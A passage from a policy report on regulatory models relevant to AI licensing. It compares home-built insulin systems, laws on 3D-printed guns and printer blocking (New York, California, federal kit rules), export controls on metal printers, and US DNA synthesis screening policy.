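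The main measure was the share of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL. This rose from 61 to 71 per cent in the group using the algorithm and fell from 58 to 55 per cent in the comparison group. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the algorithm group spent 14 percentage points more time in that range, or almost three and a half hours more a day. Nobody in either group had severe low glucose or ketoacidosis, a dangerous condition caused by too little insulin. Two people in the algorithm group left the trial because of connection problems.

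The CREATE trial tested the algorithm more than the process of building a system at home. The researchers provided the equipment and supported the participants, whereas an ordinary home builder might enter a wrong setting or miss an update. A trial of 97 people could also easily miss a rare but fatal fault.

An American study came closer to ordinary use. Lum, Bailey and colleagues (2021), in *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop*, followed 558 people who had set up Loop, an open-source system for Apple phones, alone or with the community's instructions. Their time in the target range rose from 67 to 73 per cent over six months. The study had no comparison group, and the participants already controlled their diabetes well, so the result may not apply to people with less skill or motivation. Some of the researchers worked for Tidepool, a non-profit that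 was developing its own version of Loop.

It is less certain whether home-built systems outperform commercial ones. *A scoping review of Do-It-Yourself Automated Insulin Delivery system (DIY AID) use* includes a British study of 68 people in which home builders spent 79 per cent of their time in range, against 68 per cent for users of Medtronic's 670G, an early commercial system. But patients had chosen their own systems, and those who build one are probably unusually committed. Wilkinson and de Bock (2023), in *Analysis of "Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System"*, discuss a randomised trial of another open-source system, AndroidAPS, with 20 participants. They did about as well as users of commercial systems and had no safety problems, though each treatment period lasted only four weeks.

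### What a strict licence would have prevented

If the FDA had required a licence from everyone who built an insulin system, even for personal use, few patients could have paid for the trials and paperwork. Those who obeyed the law would have waited for the first commercial hybrid system, which reached American patients in 2017, two years after OpenAPS shared its design. If CREATE is a fair guide, each would have spent about three fewer hours a day in the target range while waiting. People who could not afford the commercial system, or lived where it was not sold, would have waited longer.

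A licence might have prevented the overdose that the FDA reported in 2019, and perhaps other unreported ones. But ordinary insulin treatment is dangerous too, since patients who calculate their own doses also make mistakes. Judging by the published studies, the benefits of letting people build these systems look considerably larger than the harm. That conclusion depends on who bears the risk. Adults who build a system for themselves mostly risk their own health and have every reason to be careful, whereas a parent who builds one for a small child is taking that risk for someone else. The youngest participant in the Loop study was one year old.

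A drone can fall on a stranger, and an altered language model can help its owner defraud thousands of people without endangering the owner. The success of insulin systems built for personal use is therefore a weak argument for exempting everything people make for themselves. An exemption for altered AI models might reasonably cover private use that affects only the user, though that limit would be hard to enforce.

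Tidepool showed that a home-built design can later pass through the licensing system. It submitted its version of Loop to the FDA, using data from people who had already built the system themselves, and received clearance in January 2023. *Closed-loop systems* describes it as the first open-source project to get this clearance, but notes that it was still not on sale in 2024. The pump company Sequel began selling a system based on Tidepool's software in 2025, ten years after the first home builders shared their design. Patients who don't want to compile their own software can now get a tested product that a company is responsible for, and the free code is still available to those who do.

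## Printed firearms: from licensing gunmakers to regulating printers

American federal law also has an own-use exemption for guns, even though a home-made gun can easily hurt other people, while a patient who builds an insulin system mostly risks their own health. The main licensing law dates from 1968, when few people could make a reliable gun at home. Kits and 3D printers have since made this much easier. Federal regulators responded in 2022 with a rule on companies that sell kits, and in 2026 New York and California passed laws aimed at companies that sell printers.

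### The federal licence for gunmakers

The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires businesses that make, import or deal in guns to hold a federal licence. They must keep sales records and check buyers' backgrounds, and makers and importers must put a serial number on every gun. This is a production licence, and it also covers companies that copy someone else's design. For example, many companies make versions of the pistol that John Browning designed for the US Army before the First World War. Each of them needs a licence, even though the patents expired long ago.

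The serial numbers and records let police follow a gun from the factory to its first retail buyer. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives identified that buyer in 77 per cent of the traces that police requested from 2017 to 2021, according to its report *Protecting America from Trafficked Firearms*. The government told the Supreme Court that tracing home-made guns without serial numbers, often called ghost guns, had proved "almost entirely futile".

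People who make a gun for themselves generally need no federal licence and don't have to add a serial number. They must be legally allowed to own a gun, and they can't make certain weapons, such as machine guns. Anyone who makes guns to sell as a business needs a licence. The exemption mattered little in 1968 because the equipment, materials and designs were too expensive for most individuals.

### Kits and the 2022 rule

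Companies later began selling kits of parts that buyers could finish and assemble at home. Some argued that a kit was not yet a firearm, so they could sell it without a licence, a background check or a serial number. The buyers needed no licence either, because they were making the guns for their own use.

ATF closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect in August 2022. It treats a kit as a firearm if the buyer can readily turn it into a working gun, judged by the time, skill and equipment needed. The rule also covers some unfinished frames and receivers, the parts that house a gun's firing mechanism. Sellers of these products need a licence, like any other gun dealer. The rule does not cover material that is not yet recognisable as part of a weapon.

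Gunmakers and hobbyists sued before ATF could enforce the rule. They argued that the 1968 Act never allows the bureau to regulate kits or unfinished frames, however close to completion. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). Justice Gorsuch's opinion relied on a kit called "Buy Build Shoot", which a novice had turned into a pistol in 21 minutes during an ATF test. He reasoned that the Act expressly counts a starter gun as a weapon, even though converting one to fire bullets can take up to an hour, so a kit that takes no more work can also count. The court applied similar reasoning to unfinished frames that need only minutes of work with common tools.

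The ruling was fairly narrow. The court held that the Act covers at least some kits and some unfinished frames, which was enough to defeat a challenge to the whole rule. It did not decide how incomplete a kit must be to fall outside the Act, a problem Gorsuch compared to removing grains from a heap of sand until it is no longer a heap. Sellers of less complete kits can still argue that the rule does not lawfully apply to them. The court was interpreting the 1968 Act, so it did not settle what the constitutional right to bear arms protects.

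In April 2026, the gun news site AmmoLand announced a replacement for the rule in *ATF Set to Introduce New Frames and Receivers Rule* (2026), but its *ATF to Keep Biden-Era Frames and Receivers Rule in Place* (2026) reported the same month that the challengers' lawyers had learned that none was coming. A separate ATF proposal would end the rule's requirement that dealers keep their records indefinitely. According to the law-firm alert *ATF Announces Historic Firearms Regulatory Reform Package Emphasizing Modernization and Burden Reduction*, the bureau was considering 20 or 30 years instead.

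Licensing kit sellers works because somebody has to sell the kit. A person with a 3D printer can start from a design file and a spool of plastic. No court would call the plastic an unfinished gun, and the shop that sells it has no particular reason to check the buyer's background.

### What police recover

ATF's *Privately Made Firearms* gives the number of suspected privately made guns that police recovered and reported to the bureau for tracing:

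| Year | Guns |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,629 |
| 2018 | 2,648 |
| 2019 | 5,926 |
| 2020 | 8,504 |
| 2021 | 19,273 |
| 2022 | 27,232 |
| 2023 | 27,490 |

The total is 92,702, and ATF links these guns to about 1,700 homicide-related offences. But the bureau warns that traced guns are not a random sample and that not all of them were used in crime. Police have also become better at recognising and reporting home-made guns, which probably explains part of the rise. Many guns go unreported, because only about 55 per cent of American police agencies used ATF's tracing system in 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces ATF's Publication of Final Volume of National Firearms Commerce*.

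The count barely rose in 2023, the first full year of the kit rule. The rule may well have helped, but we can't tell from these figures, because at least 17 states had passed their own laws by then, and a gun that police found in 2023 may have come from a kit sold years earlier.

The figures also don't show how many of the guns were printed, because ATF sorts them by type, such as pistol or rifle, and not by how they were made. The earlier guns were typically pistols made from kits, and ATF says police have found more printed ones recently. ATF improved the reporting of printed guns in its tracing system only in August 2024. New York's new law requires police to report printed guns to the state, which should lead to better figures.

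The count also includes conversion devices, small parts that make a semi-automatic gun fire continuously. Police recovered and traced 658 of these in 2019 and 5,816 in 2023. Federal law treats each one as a machine gun, even when it isn't attached to a weapon.

One of ATF's cases shows how existing law deals with people who print guns. In November 2021, officers searched the Wisconsin home of a convicted felon and found several printers in the basement, along with printed gun parts and a working plastic pistol that did not set off an airport-type metal detector. He was trading guns for methamphetamine. As a felon he could not legally own any gun, whoever made it, and he was sentenced to 46 months. Existing law was therefore adequate once the police knew about him. A licence that included a background check would have stopped him from buying a gun in a shop, but he could get a printer without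 any similar check.

### New York's rules for printers and files

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on 27 May 2026 as part of the state budget. It forbids anyone to sell or deliver a 3D printer in the state unless the printer has "blocking technology", which must check each design and refuse to print guns or illegal gun parts. The law defines printers to include computer-controlled machines that cut shapes out of solid material, so a workshop that mills engine parts could also need a machine with a blocker.

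The sales ban won't start for some time. New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026), the text of the statute, sets out these steps:

1. State bodies set up a working group of experts within 90 days of the section taking effect.
2. The group recommends minimum standards within a year of first meeting.
3. The state issues rules within nine months of receiving the recommendations.
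4. The sales ban begins a year after the rules.

If everyone uses all the time allowed, the ban will begin in 2029. But if the working group reports that blocking is not technologically feasible, the state doesn't have to issue rules until the group changes its mind.

New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026) contains an exception for licensed gunmakers. A buyer who holds both a state gunsmith licence and a federal firearms licence can ask the attorney general for permission to buy a printer without a blocker. The attorney general checks the licences and authorises the sale in writing. New York will then have a kind of production licence for unrestricted printers, but only gunmakers can get one. A university laboratory whose designs kept setting off the blocker would have no obvious way to apply.

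New York law also restricts design files. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. Penal Law Section 265.10*, it is a misdemeanour to knowingly give gun-printing code to somebody who lacks both licences. It is also a misdemeanour to possess the code with intent to make a gun illegally or to pass the code to certain people in New York. The ban on giving someone the code has exceptions, for example when the sender reasonably believes the recipient won't misuse it, or when neither is in the state. Making a ghost gun is a felony in New York, so the state gives home gunmakers much less freedom than federal law does.

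### California waits for a standard

California's AB 2047, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 26 September 2026, also targets printer sales, but its main rule may never take effect. The rule depends first on whether ASTM International, a private organisation that writes technical standards, publishes one for blocking technology. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), the state's Department of Justice must check every three months, starting no later than July 2027, whether ASTM has done so.

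If ASTM writes a standard that shows blocking is feasible, the department has two years to publish its own requirements, and the sales ban starts a year after that. If the department finds such a standard in July 2027, the ban could start in July 2030, or earlier if the department works quickly. If no standard exists by 1 July 2029, the department can stop looking. The law does not require ASTM to write one, and ASTM's committees usually include manufacturers, who have little reason to hurry.

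The bill was much stricter in June, when the California Senate Judiciary Committee summarised it in *AB 2047* (2026). Legislators cut it back in August, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) show.

| | Bill in June 2026 | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Department publishes guidance by September 2028 | Department waits for an ASTM standard |
| Manufacturers' declarations | Compulsory for each model | Department may require them |
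| Public list of permitted printers | Yes | Not required |
| Start of the sales ban | 1 December 2029 | A year after the department's requirements, if any |
| Disabling a blocker in order to make guns | A new crime | No new crime |

An even earlier version would have had the state certify the detection software. Certification and a list of permitted models would have made the bill resemble a licensing system for printer makers, while the signed law is closer to a product safety rule. The law exempts only printers used exclusively to make film and theatre props. Legislators dropped an exemption for printers sold only to certain industries, such as aerospace, though the department can create exemptions later.

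Neither state bans owning a printer without a blocker or requires manufacturers to add one to machines already sold. California's ban covers sales and paid transfers, so owners could keep an old printer or give it away but not sell it. New York's wording also covers delivery, which might include gifts. Anyone who wants an unrestricted printer has years to buy one before either ban begins. Printers wear out, unlike downloaded model weights, so the number of old ones should gradually fall. But hobbyists have long built printers from ordinary motors and electronics. The RepRap project, which started in Britain in 2005, designed one that could print many of its own plastic parts.

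Regulating printer companies is still more practical than regulating printer owners. There are far fewer companies, they are easier to identify and find, and most hobbyists would rather buy a machine than build one. But a printer company, unlike a gunmaker, sells a general-purpose tool and can't know what its customers will make, so the law relies on software to check each print job.

### How a printer would recognise a gun part

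A design file for a 3D printer describes a shape, which software usually converts into a second file listing the printer's movements. Under New York's definition, a detector may need to examine either kind of file. Barros Farrar explains in *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* that the detector would compare the design with a database of known gun parts and block the printing of anything similar enough.

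Somebody has to decide what counts as "sufficiently similar". A looser threshold blocks more gun parts but also more harmless objects, because many gun parts look like pipes, hooks or other common items. Blocking copies of banknotes is easier for office copiers, because central banks issue only a few designs and print a pattern on them for machines to detect. People who design guns have no reason to mark their files in the same way.

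Even a fairly accurate detector would mostly block harmless jobs, because gun parts are probably a tiny share of everything people print. Suppose that a fraction *p* of jobs are gun parts, that the detector catches a fraction *s* of them, and that it wrongly blocks a fraction *f* of the harmless jobs. Then:

share of blocks that are correct = (p × s) ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose one print job in 100,000 is a gun part, and the detector catches 95 per cent of gun parts but wrongly blocks 1 per cent of everything else. These rates are hypothetical. Out of 10 million jobs, 100 would be gun parts, and the detector would stop 95 of them. It would also stop about 100,000 harmless jobs, so only about one block in 1,050 would be correct.

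A lower false alarm rate helps a great deal, as the next table shows with the other two assumptions unchanged.

| Harmless jobs wrongly blocked | Wrong blocks in 10 million jobs | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 100,000 | 1 in 1,050 |
| 0.1% | About 10,000 | 1 in 106 |
| 0.01% | About 1,000 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.001% | About 100 | 1 in 2 |

For half of the blocks to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to be about as low as the assumed share of gun parts, one in 100,000. If gun parts were more common, a less accurate detector would be enough.

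How much these errors matter depends on what happens after a printer blocks a job. Neither state's law requires printers to report their owners to the police. If the machine only refuses the job, a school that prints 2,000 objects a year would lose about 20 of them at a 1 per cent error rate, which is a nuisance. At 0.01 per cent it would lose one every five years. But if officials later required printers to report blocked jobs, the police would receive about 1,050 reports for each real gun part at the 1 per cent rate, and would soon stop reading them.

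Both states leave the permitted error rates to later standards. New York's working group must recommend minimum performance for detectors, and whether it considers them feasible will probably depend on how many false alarms it will tolerate. If it sets only a minimum detection rate, manufacturers could comply with a detector that blocks far too many harmless prints.

### Everytown and the Electronic Frontier Foundation

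Everytown for Gun Safety, an American campaign group, supported both laws. It announced the California bill jointly with the bill's author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. Her office's *Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan and Everytown for Gun Safety Announce Legislation Requiring Safety Features* (2026) cites the group's data from 20 cities as evidence that printed guns are a growing threat. Everytown's *Leading the Way* reports that police in San Jose found 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns and two printers in an 18-year-old's bedroom. The city of Los Angeles and the state's organisations of police chiefs, doctors and teachers also supported the bill.

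Blocking could be useful even if it stops only some people. Supporters expect many would-be gunmakers to give up if their printer blocks the job, and Barros Farrar notes that laws have changed behaviour before by taking away the easiest option. This seems plausible for teenagers who act on impulse with an ordinary home printer. In 2022 and 2023, people under 25 had 39 per cent of the traced home-made guns whose holder's age was known. Blocking seems much less likely to deter someone like the Wisconsin felon, who had several printers and a business to protect.

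Supporters also expect the effect to spread to other states, because New York and California are such large markets that manufacturers may prefer to fit a blocker to every printer they sell in the United States. California's amendments weakened that incentive, because for now manufacturers have only New York's deadline to plan for.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposes the approach. *As California Debates AB 2047, New York’s Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns* (2026) reports that EFF and Adafruit, a New York electronics company, doubt that printers can reliably recognise gun parts. Adafruit points out that a printer only follows instructions, without identifying the object it is making. Printers also run on many different programs, some open-source, which makes it hard to install one detector on all of them. David Tobin, who makes videos about 3D printing,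 says that making these guns is already illegal and wants the authorities to enforce existing laws.

EFF also worries about surveillance. A detector has to inspect every design, including a company's unreleased product or a patient's prosthetic, and printers might eventually restrict other kinds of files. Barros Farrar describes fears that governments could block protest items, such as the printed whistles that demonstrators used against immigration raids, or that companies could use the system to stop people from printing spare parts. Neither state plans to do either. Blocking spare parts seems the more likely of the two, since a database of forbidden shapes would be useful to any manufacturer that sells expensive replacements.

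Some of these risks depend on where the check takes place. If the printer compares designs with a database stored on the machine, nobody else needs to see them, although the database will need updates. If the printer sends each design to a company's server, the company could keep a copy. New York's statute allows a detector to be a "software service" and does not specify where it must run. A rule that designs may not leave the owner's machine would address much of the privacy objection but would not reduce false alarms.

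A detector also needs gun files to compare designs with. New York authorises a state library of these files, open to printer manufacturers and approved experts, with safeguards against misuse. California protects people who share such files solely to develop blocking technology. Both arrangements are sensible, though a leak from New York's library would spread a well-organised collection of the files the state is trying to contain.

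### Whether a design file is speech

The restrictions on files raise a constitutional question that the kit rule did not, because a design file, like a file of model weights, is both information and a tool. The First Amendment strongly protects information from government control, especially from rules that require official permission before publishing.

The leading early case was about encryption. In the 1990s the US government classed encryption software as a munition, so Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, needed an export licence to publish a program he had written. He sued with EFF's help, and in 1999 a federal appeals court agreed that source code can be speech and that the licensing rule was an unlawful restraint on publishing it. The court later withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they did. The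 opinion is therefore not binding precedent, though its argument has been influential.

Two years later another appeals court took a narrower view in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a case about a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court accepted that code is speech, but held that the government may restrict what code does when it runs, as long as the restriction isn't aimed at the ideas in the code and doesn't burden much more speech than necessary. This reasoning fits gun files fairly well, because most people who download one want to print it.

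In 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company, published files for a mostly plastic pistol. The State Department told it to take them down because putting them online might count as exporting weapons data without a licence. By then people had downloaded the files about 100,000 times. The company sued, and in 2016 an appeals court refused to let it publish while the case continued. The judges did not decide whether the files were speech. They noted that files put online during the case would stay available even if the government won.

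The government settled in 2018 and agreed to allow publication, but a group of states got a court order blocking the settlement. In 2020 the Trump administration moved control of most gun exports to the Commerce Department, and in 2021 an appeals court allowed the change to go ahead. The department's export rules normally exempt published material, such as open model weights, but they still require a licence to post a file online if it is ready to feed into a machine that will make a gun or its frame. The federal government therefore already requires a licence to publish one kind of file, although copies of many gun designs have been circulating for years.

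New Jersey made it a crime in 2018 to give such files to people in the state who are not licensed manufacturers, and Defense Distributed challenged that law too. In early 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the company's case. The court held that code is not automatically protected speech, so judges must look at what the particular code expresses and does. It found that the company had not described its files in enough detail to show that they were protected.

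That ruling helps New York, whose law resembles New Jersey's, but does not bind the courts there, because New York falls under the court that decided *Corley*. The New York law's exceptions for licensed recipients and for senders who reasonably believe the file will be used lawfully may help the state argue that it is targeting guns and not ideas. It is less clear whether the exceptions cover a journalist who publishes a file to illustrate a story, because he can't form a belief about each of a million readers. As Barros Farrar notes, *VanDerStok* did not decide whether such code is more like speech or a gun part.

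Compulsory blockers in printers are probably easier to defend than restrictions on files, because they leave people free to read, discuss and share a design and interfere only when someone tries to print it. A printer owner could still object that the software blocks lawful sculptures or props, so the false alarm rate may matter in court as well.

### Export controls on industrial printers

Industrial metal printers raise a different worry, which is that governments might use them to make parts for missiles or nuclear equipment. In *The Challenge of Emerging Technologies to Non-proliferation Efforts* (2018), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Kolja Brockmann and Robert Kelley found that printing could already produce some export-controlled parts, but that it still required considerable expertise and further work on the part after printing. The international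 groups that coordinate export controls had discussed the printers but had not added specific controls on them. Existing rules covered some of the metal powders and the transfer of designs for controlled parts.

In September 2024 the United States, in coordination with allied governments, began requiring export licences for some advanced metal printers. These machines are a more promising target for regulation than home printers. They typically cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, come from a limited number of companies and need regular servicing. A supplier can therefore ask who the customer is and later refuse to service a machine that has reached an unauthorised user. Advanced AI chips are similar in these respects.

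The licence for the printer does not cover everything its owner receives. SIPRI's researchers were concerned about digital files that tell a printer how to make a controlled part, since an engineer can email one abroad without passing a customs officer. Sending a file may require its own licence, but enforcement depends largely on companies tracking what their staff share. Once a foreign workshop has both the printer and the file, it can make more copies of the part and needs only powder and repairs from the exporter.

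## DNA synthesis: approved suppliers for material that can reproduce

A laboratory with a sample of DNA may never need its supplier again, unlike a workshop that prints metal parts. Laboratories routinely copy DNA they already have, and a virus or bacterium built from it could reproduce on its own. Any check on the supplier therefore has to work before the first copy exists.

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, so anyone can write down a gene using four letters. Public databases contain the sequences of many dangerous germs because researchers need them to track outbreaks and develop vaccines, and no government could now recall them. But a sequence can't infect anyone until someone turns it into physical DNA and then, with considerable skill, uses that DNA to produce a working organism.

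Most laboratories order their DNA from specialist companies. Some make it themselves with a benchtop synthesiser, a machine that assembles DNA from a file. US government guidance in the Federal Register (2023) called these machines increasingly common. Rules on the companies and the machines apply to whoever makes the DNA, regardless of who discovered or designed the sequence. They come close to a licence for those who make copies, which AI lacks.

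### How a supplier screens an order

Suppliers began screening voluntarily. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace the practice to 2002, when researchers showed they could make poliovirus chemically. Private developers had written screening software by the mid-2000s. In 2009 leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common procedure, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. The federal government issued its first guidance a year later.

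Companies differ in the details, but screening generally has three parts:

1. The supplier checks who the customer is.
2. Software compares the order with a database of sequences from known pathogens and toxins.
3. If the software finds a possible match, staff look into the customer's institution and the intended use, and decide whether to make the DNA.

The third step makes false alarms less harmful than they would be in a 3D printer that blocks gun parts, because a DNA supplier can call the customer's university, while the printer can only refuse to print. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, but the same order from someone with no laboratory would be much more suspicious. Websites that host AI models rarely learn why someone wants a download.

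Relying on human judgement also makes the results uneven. Gammack, who runs the DNA manufacturer Ansa Biotechnologies, concedes in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that deciding who has a legitimate reason to order a dangerous sequence can be subjective. He wants standards that an auditor could check.

### Published tests of the software

A study in *Science* in October 2025 found that, in computer tests, suppliers' screening software missed some proteins that the researchers had redesigned with AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The researchers did not show that any of the designs would be dangerous. The screening companies quickly sent out fixes, before the paper appeared, but this depended on well-meaning researchers finding the gap first, and the fixes protect only suppliers that install them.

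A newer tool from Ben-Gurion University in Israel picked out every sequence of concern in its test data and raised no false alarms, as Tin Tức's *Israel phát triển công cụ ngăn việc lợi dụng ADN tổng hợp* reports from a paper in *Nature Communications*. But if a tool raises no false alarms on *n* harmless orders, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its true false alarm rate is below about 3/*n*. For a test with 1,000 harmless orders, that limit would be 0.3 per cent, so a supplier with 100,000 orders a year might still have up to 300 needless investigations, which a large company could probably manage.

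Both studies tested software, so they do not show how often a supplier's staff follow up a warning properly, which may matter as much. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biological security. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of DNA companies and benchtop manufacturers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure refers only to companies that screen, just meeting both targets would still leave 28 per cent of companies (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) that either don't screen or fail the test.

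### The 2024 framework and its change of test

The Biden administration made screening, until then voluntary, a condition of federal research money. The White House science office's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), issued under Biden's executive order on AI, told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screened. Suppliers could vouch for themselves by posting a statement on a public website or sending one to the customer and the funding agency, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Providers* (2025). Eurofins Genomics' *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance* is one such statement.

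The buying rule was due to start on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework. That summer, ARI (2025), an advocacy group, warned of "policy whiplash between administrations" unless Congress put the requirement into law. The replacement came 15 months late, and until then suppliers had little reason to invest in meeting rules the government had promised to change.

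One planned change to the old framework took effect on paper shortly before the framework ended. Until 13 October 2026, suppliers mainly had to look for stretches of DNA that resembled those of regulated germs and toxins. After that date, they had to detect sequences whose function makes them dangerous, whatever organism they come from. They also had to compare stretches of 50 nucleotides instead of 200.

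Function is the better guide to danger, because a harmless germ can share much of its DNA with a deadly relative, and a harmful gene may be on no official list. But function is harder to judge, because biologists do not know what many genes do. The government had promised guidance on how to apply the new test, but *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) noted on 2 October, 11 days before the change, that the guidance had not appeared. Two companies acting in good faith could therefore have read the same order differently.

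### What the November 2026 policy requires

On 5 November the White House replaced the framework with the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research, directly or through another institution, will have to buy synthetic nucleic acids (DNA and its chemical relative RNA) and benchtop synthesisers from "Adherent Suppliers". The requirements phase in over 340 days and apply in full from October 2027.

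The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency, will verify the screening services and use simulated attacks to test both the services and the suppliers. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* adds that the health department, working with the agriculture department, will publish the list of approved suppliers.

| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
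|---|---|---|
| Evidence of compliance | The supplier's own statement | NIST verification and a public list of suppliers |
| Screening software | The supplier's choice | A screener that NIST has verified |
| What counts as dangerous | The supplier applies a general definition | NIST maintains the list and the algorithm |
| Benchtop machines | Conditions on their sale | The machine must also refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorised |
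| Suspicious orders | The supplier reports them | The screener also reports flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI |

Putting NIST in charge of the list should settle most of the confusion over gene function, because competing companies will no longer each have to decide which genes are dangerous. Suppliers must also keep their records for at least eight years, so investigators could trace old orders.

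The penalties fall mainly on buyers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation that also works on biological risks, explains in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that a violation can mean an immediate loss of funding and up to five years without federal money. One researcher's violation can count against the whole university. Universities therefore have a strong reason to supervise purchases, which a government could not easily do laboratory by laboratory. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects a great deal of extra work for their biosafety staff.

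### A buying condition in place of a licence

A company that stays off the approved list breaks no law and can keep selling to anyone who does not depend on federal research money. The policy is therefore weaker than a production licence, but it needs no new statute and no inspectors to shut down unlicensed firms.

Whether a supplier joins depends largely on how much of its business comes from federally funded buyers. Suppose a company has annual sales of *R* and a profit margin of *m*, that a share *f* of its sales goes to these buyers, and that screening and paperwork cost *C* a year. Joining pays if:

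f × m × R > C

In an invented example, a company has annual sales of $10 million, a 20 per cent margin and compliance costs of $300,000 a year. If federally funded buyers account for 40 per cent of its sales, it earns $800,000 a year from them and will join the scheme. If they account for only 5 per cent, it earns $100,000 and will do better to give them up. The dividing line is 15 per cent of sales.

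Critics say the policy's main weakness is that it doesn't cover private laboratories, companies and individuals. Suppliers that serve only these customers have little reason to pay for screening. NTI adds that even an approved supplier need not screen its private customers. Many probably will, since a company that has already paid for a screening system can extend it fairly cheaply. Esvelt hopes they do, because that would make it harder for a skilled person working alone to get DNA for an attack.

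Buying conditions can also influence people they don't legally bind. Texas A&M University's *Guidance on Purchasing of Synthetic Nucleic Acids or Synthesis Equipment* (2025) applied the 2024 rule to all its life sciences research, whoever paid for it. The rule also covered American-funded research abroad, and a foreign company that wants American university customers has the same reason to comply as a domestic one. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that access to the US market may therefore spread screening to other countries without a treaty. The effect is weaker for suppliers with few American customers, because they have little to lose by not complying.

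A government could set a similar condition for AI by requiring its contractors and grant holders to use only hosts that test their models. This might influence large hosts that want government-funded business, but not people who run downloaded models at home.

### Why suppliers want binding rules

Many DNA suppliers want more regulation than the government has given them. Gammack says that screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away, so a rival that skips it may win the order. A binding rule would remove this advantage and protect careful companies from the scandal that one careless company could bring on the whole industry. He considers a rule without audits or consequences to be voluntary in practice.

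The policy's preamble acknowledges that responsible firms have had to compete with firms that skip safeguards, and major American suppliers have endorsed legislation covering the whole US market. Outside the industry, GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), published in June, asked Congress for mandatory screening and recordkeeping, with signatures from life scientists, security experts and former White House officials. EBRC (2025), a consortium of engineering biology researchers, also recommended an enforceable framework.

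Suppliers also have a commercial interest in screening rules. A company that already screens would pay little to meet a new rule, while a start-up would first have to build or buy a system. Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself, among the risks. Large AI developers face a similar suspicion, that they favour licensing because it keeps out competitors. But the suppliers' case is stronger in one respect, because a screening rule does not stop anyone from entering the market, and a small company can hire an outside screening service. Customers would mostly lose a little time, whereas a strict licence for AI models could end the free use of open weights.

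### Bills in Congress and plans abroad

Only a statute can reach private buyers. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, introduced by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would direct the Commerce Department to make suppliers screen orders and customers. It would also set up a place at NIST for testing security tools, according to Mondaq. AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* says the bill covers every supplier that sells to US customers and provides for audits and simulated attacks. A legal duty with inspections is close to a production licence, although suppliers would not necessarily need permission before they started trading.

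The House has its own bill, H.R. 10197, which is in committee (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, 2026). Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. NTI wants their sponsors to combine them into one law that also covers resellers and benchtop manufacturers, and to pass it early in the next Congress.

| Measure | Who would have to comply | Status in late November 2026 |
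|---|---|---|
| US national policy | Federally funded buyers, and suppliers that want their business | Issued, and fully in force from October 2027 |
| Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) | All suppliers to US customers | Introduced on 29 January, not enacted |
| H.R. 10197 | Suppliers in interstate and foreign commerce | Introduced on 31 August, not enacted |
| California's AB 1864 | Suppliers in California | A proposal that lapsed unless the governor signed it by 30 September |
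| EU Biotech Act | Suppliers to the EU market | The Commission's proposal of December 2025, which needs the approval of Parliament and the member states |
| UK screening guidance | Nobody, because it is voluntary | Published in October 2024 |

Gammack credits California for trying, but thinks that differing state rules would be hard to administer and easy to avoid. Differing national rules would have the same problems. In May 2026, EIN Presswire's *Experts call on Agriculture Minister to close AI-enabled biosecurity gap* (2026) described the EU, the UK and New Zealand as still working towards requirements.

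The announcement was about a letter in which more than 120 people asked Australia's agriculture minister to block imports of synthetic DNA from suppliers that do not screen. They argued that she could do this under existing law by adding a condition to import permits. The idea is attractive for a country that buys much of its DNA from abroad, but customs officers would depend on paperwork because they cannot tell dangerous DNA from harmless DNA by looking at a tube. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* reports that even American border agents lack standard procedures for identifying suspect biological material.

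### Old machines, other routes and NIST's budget

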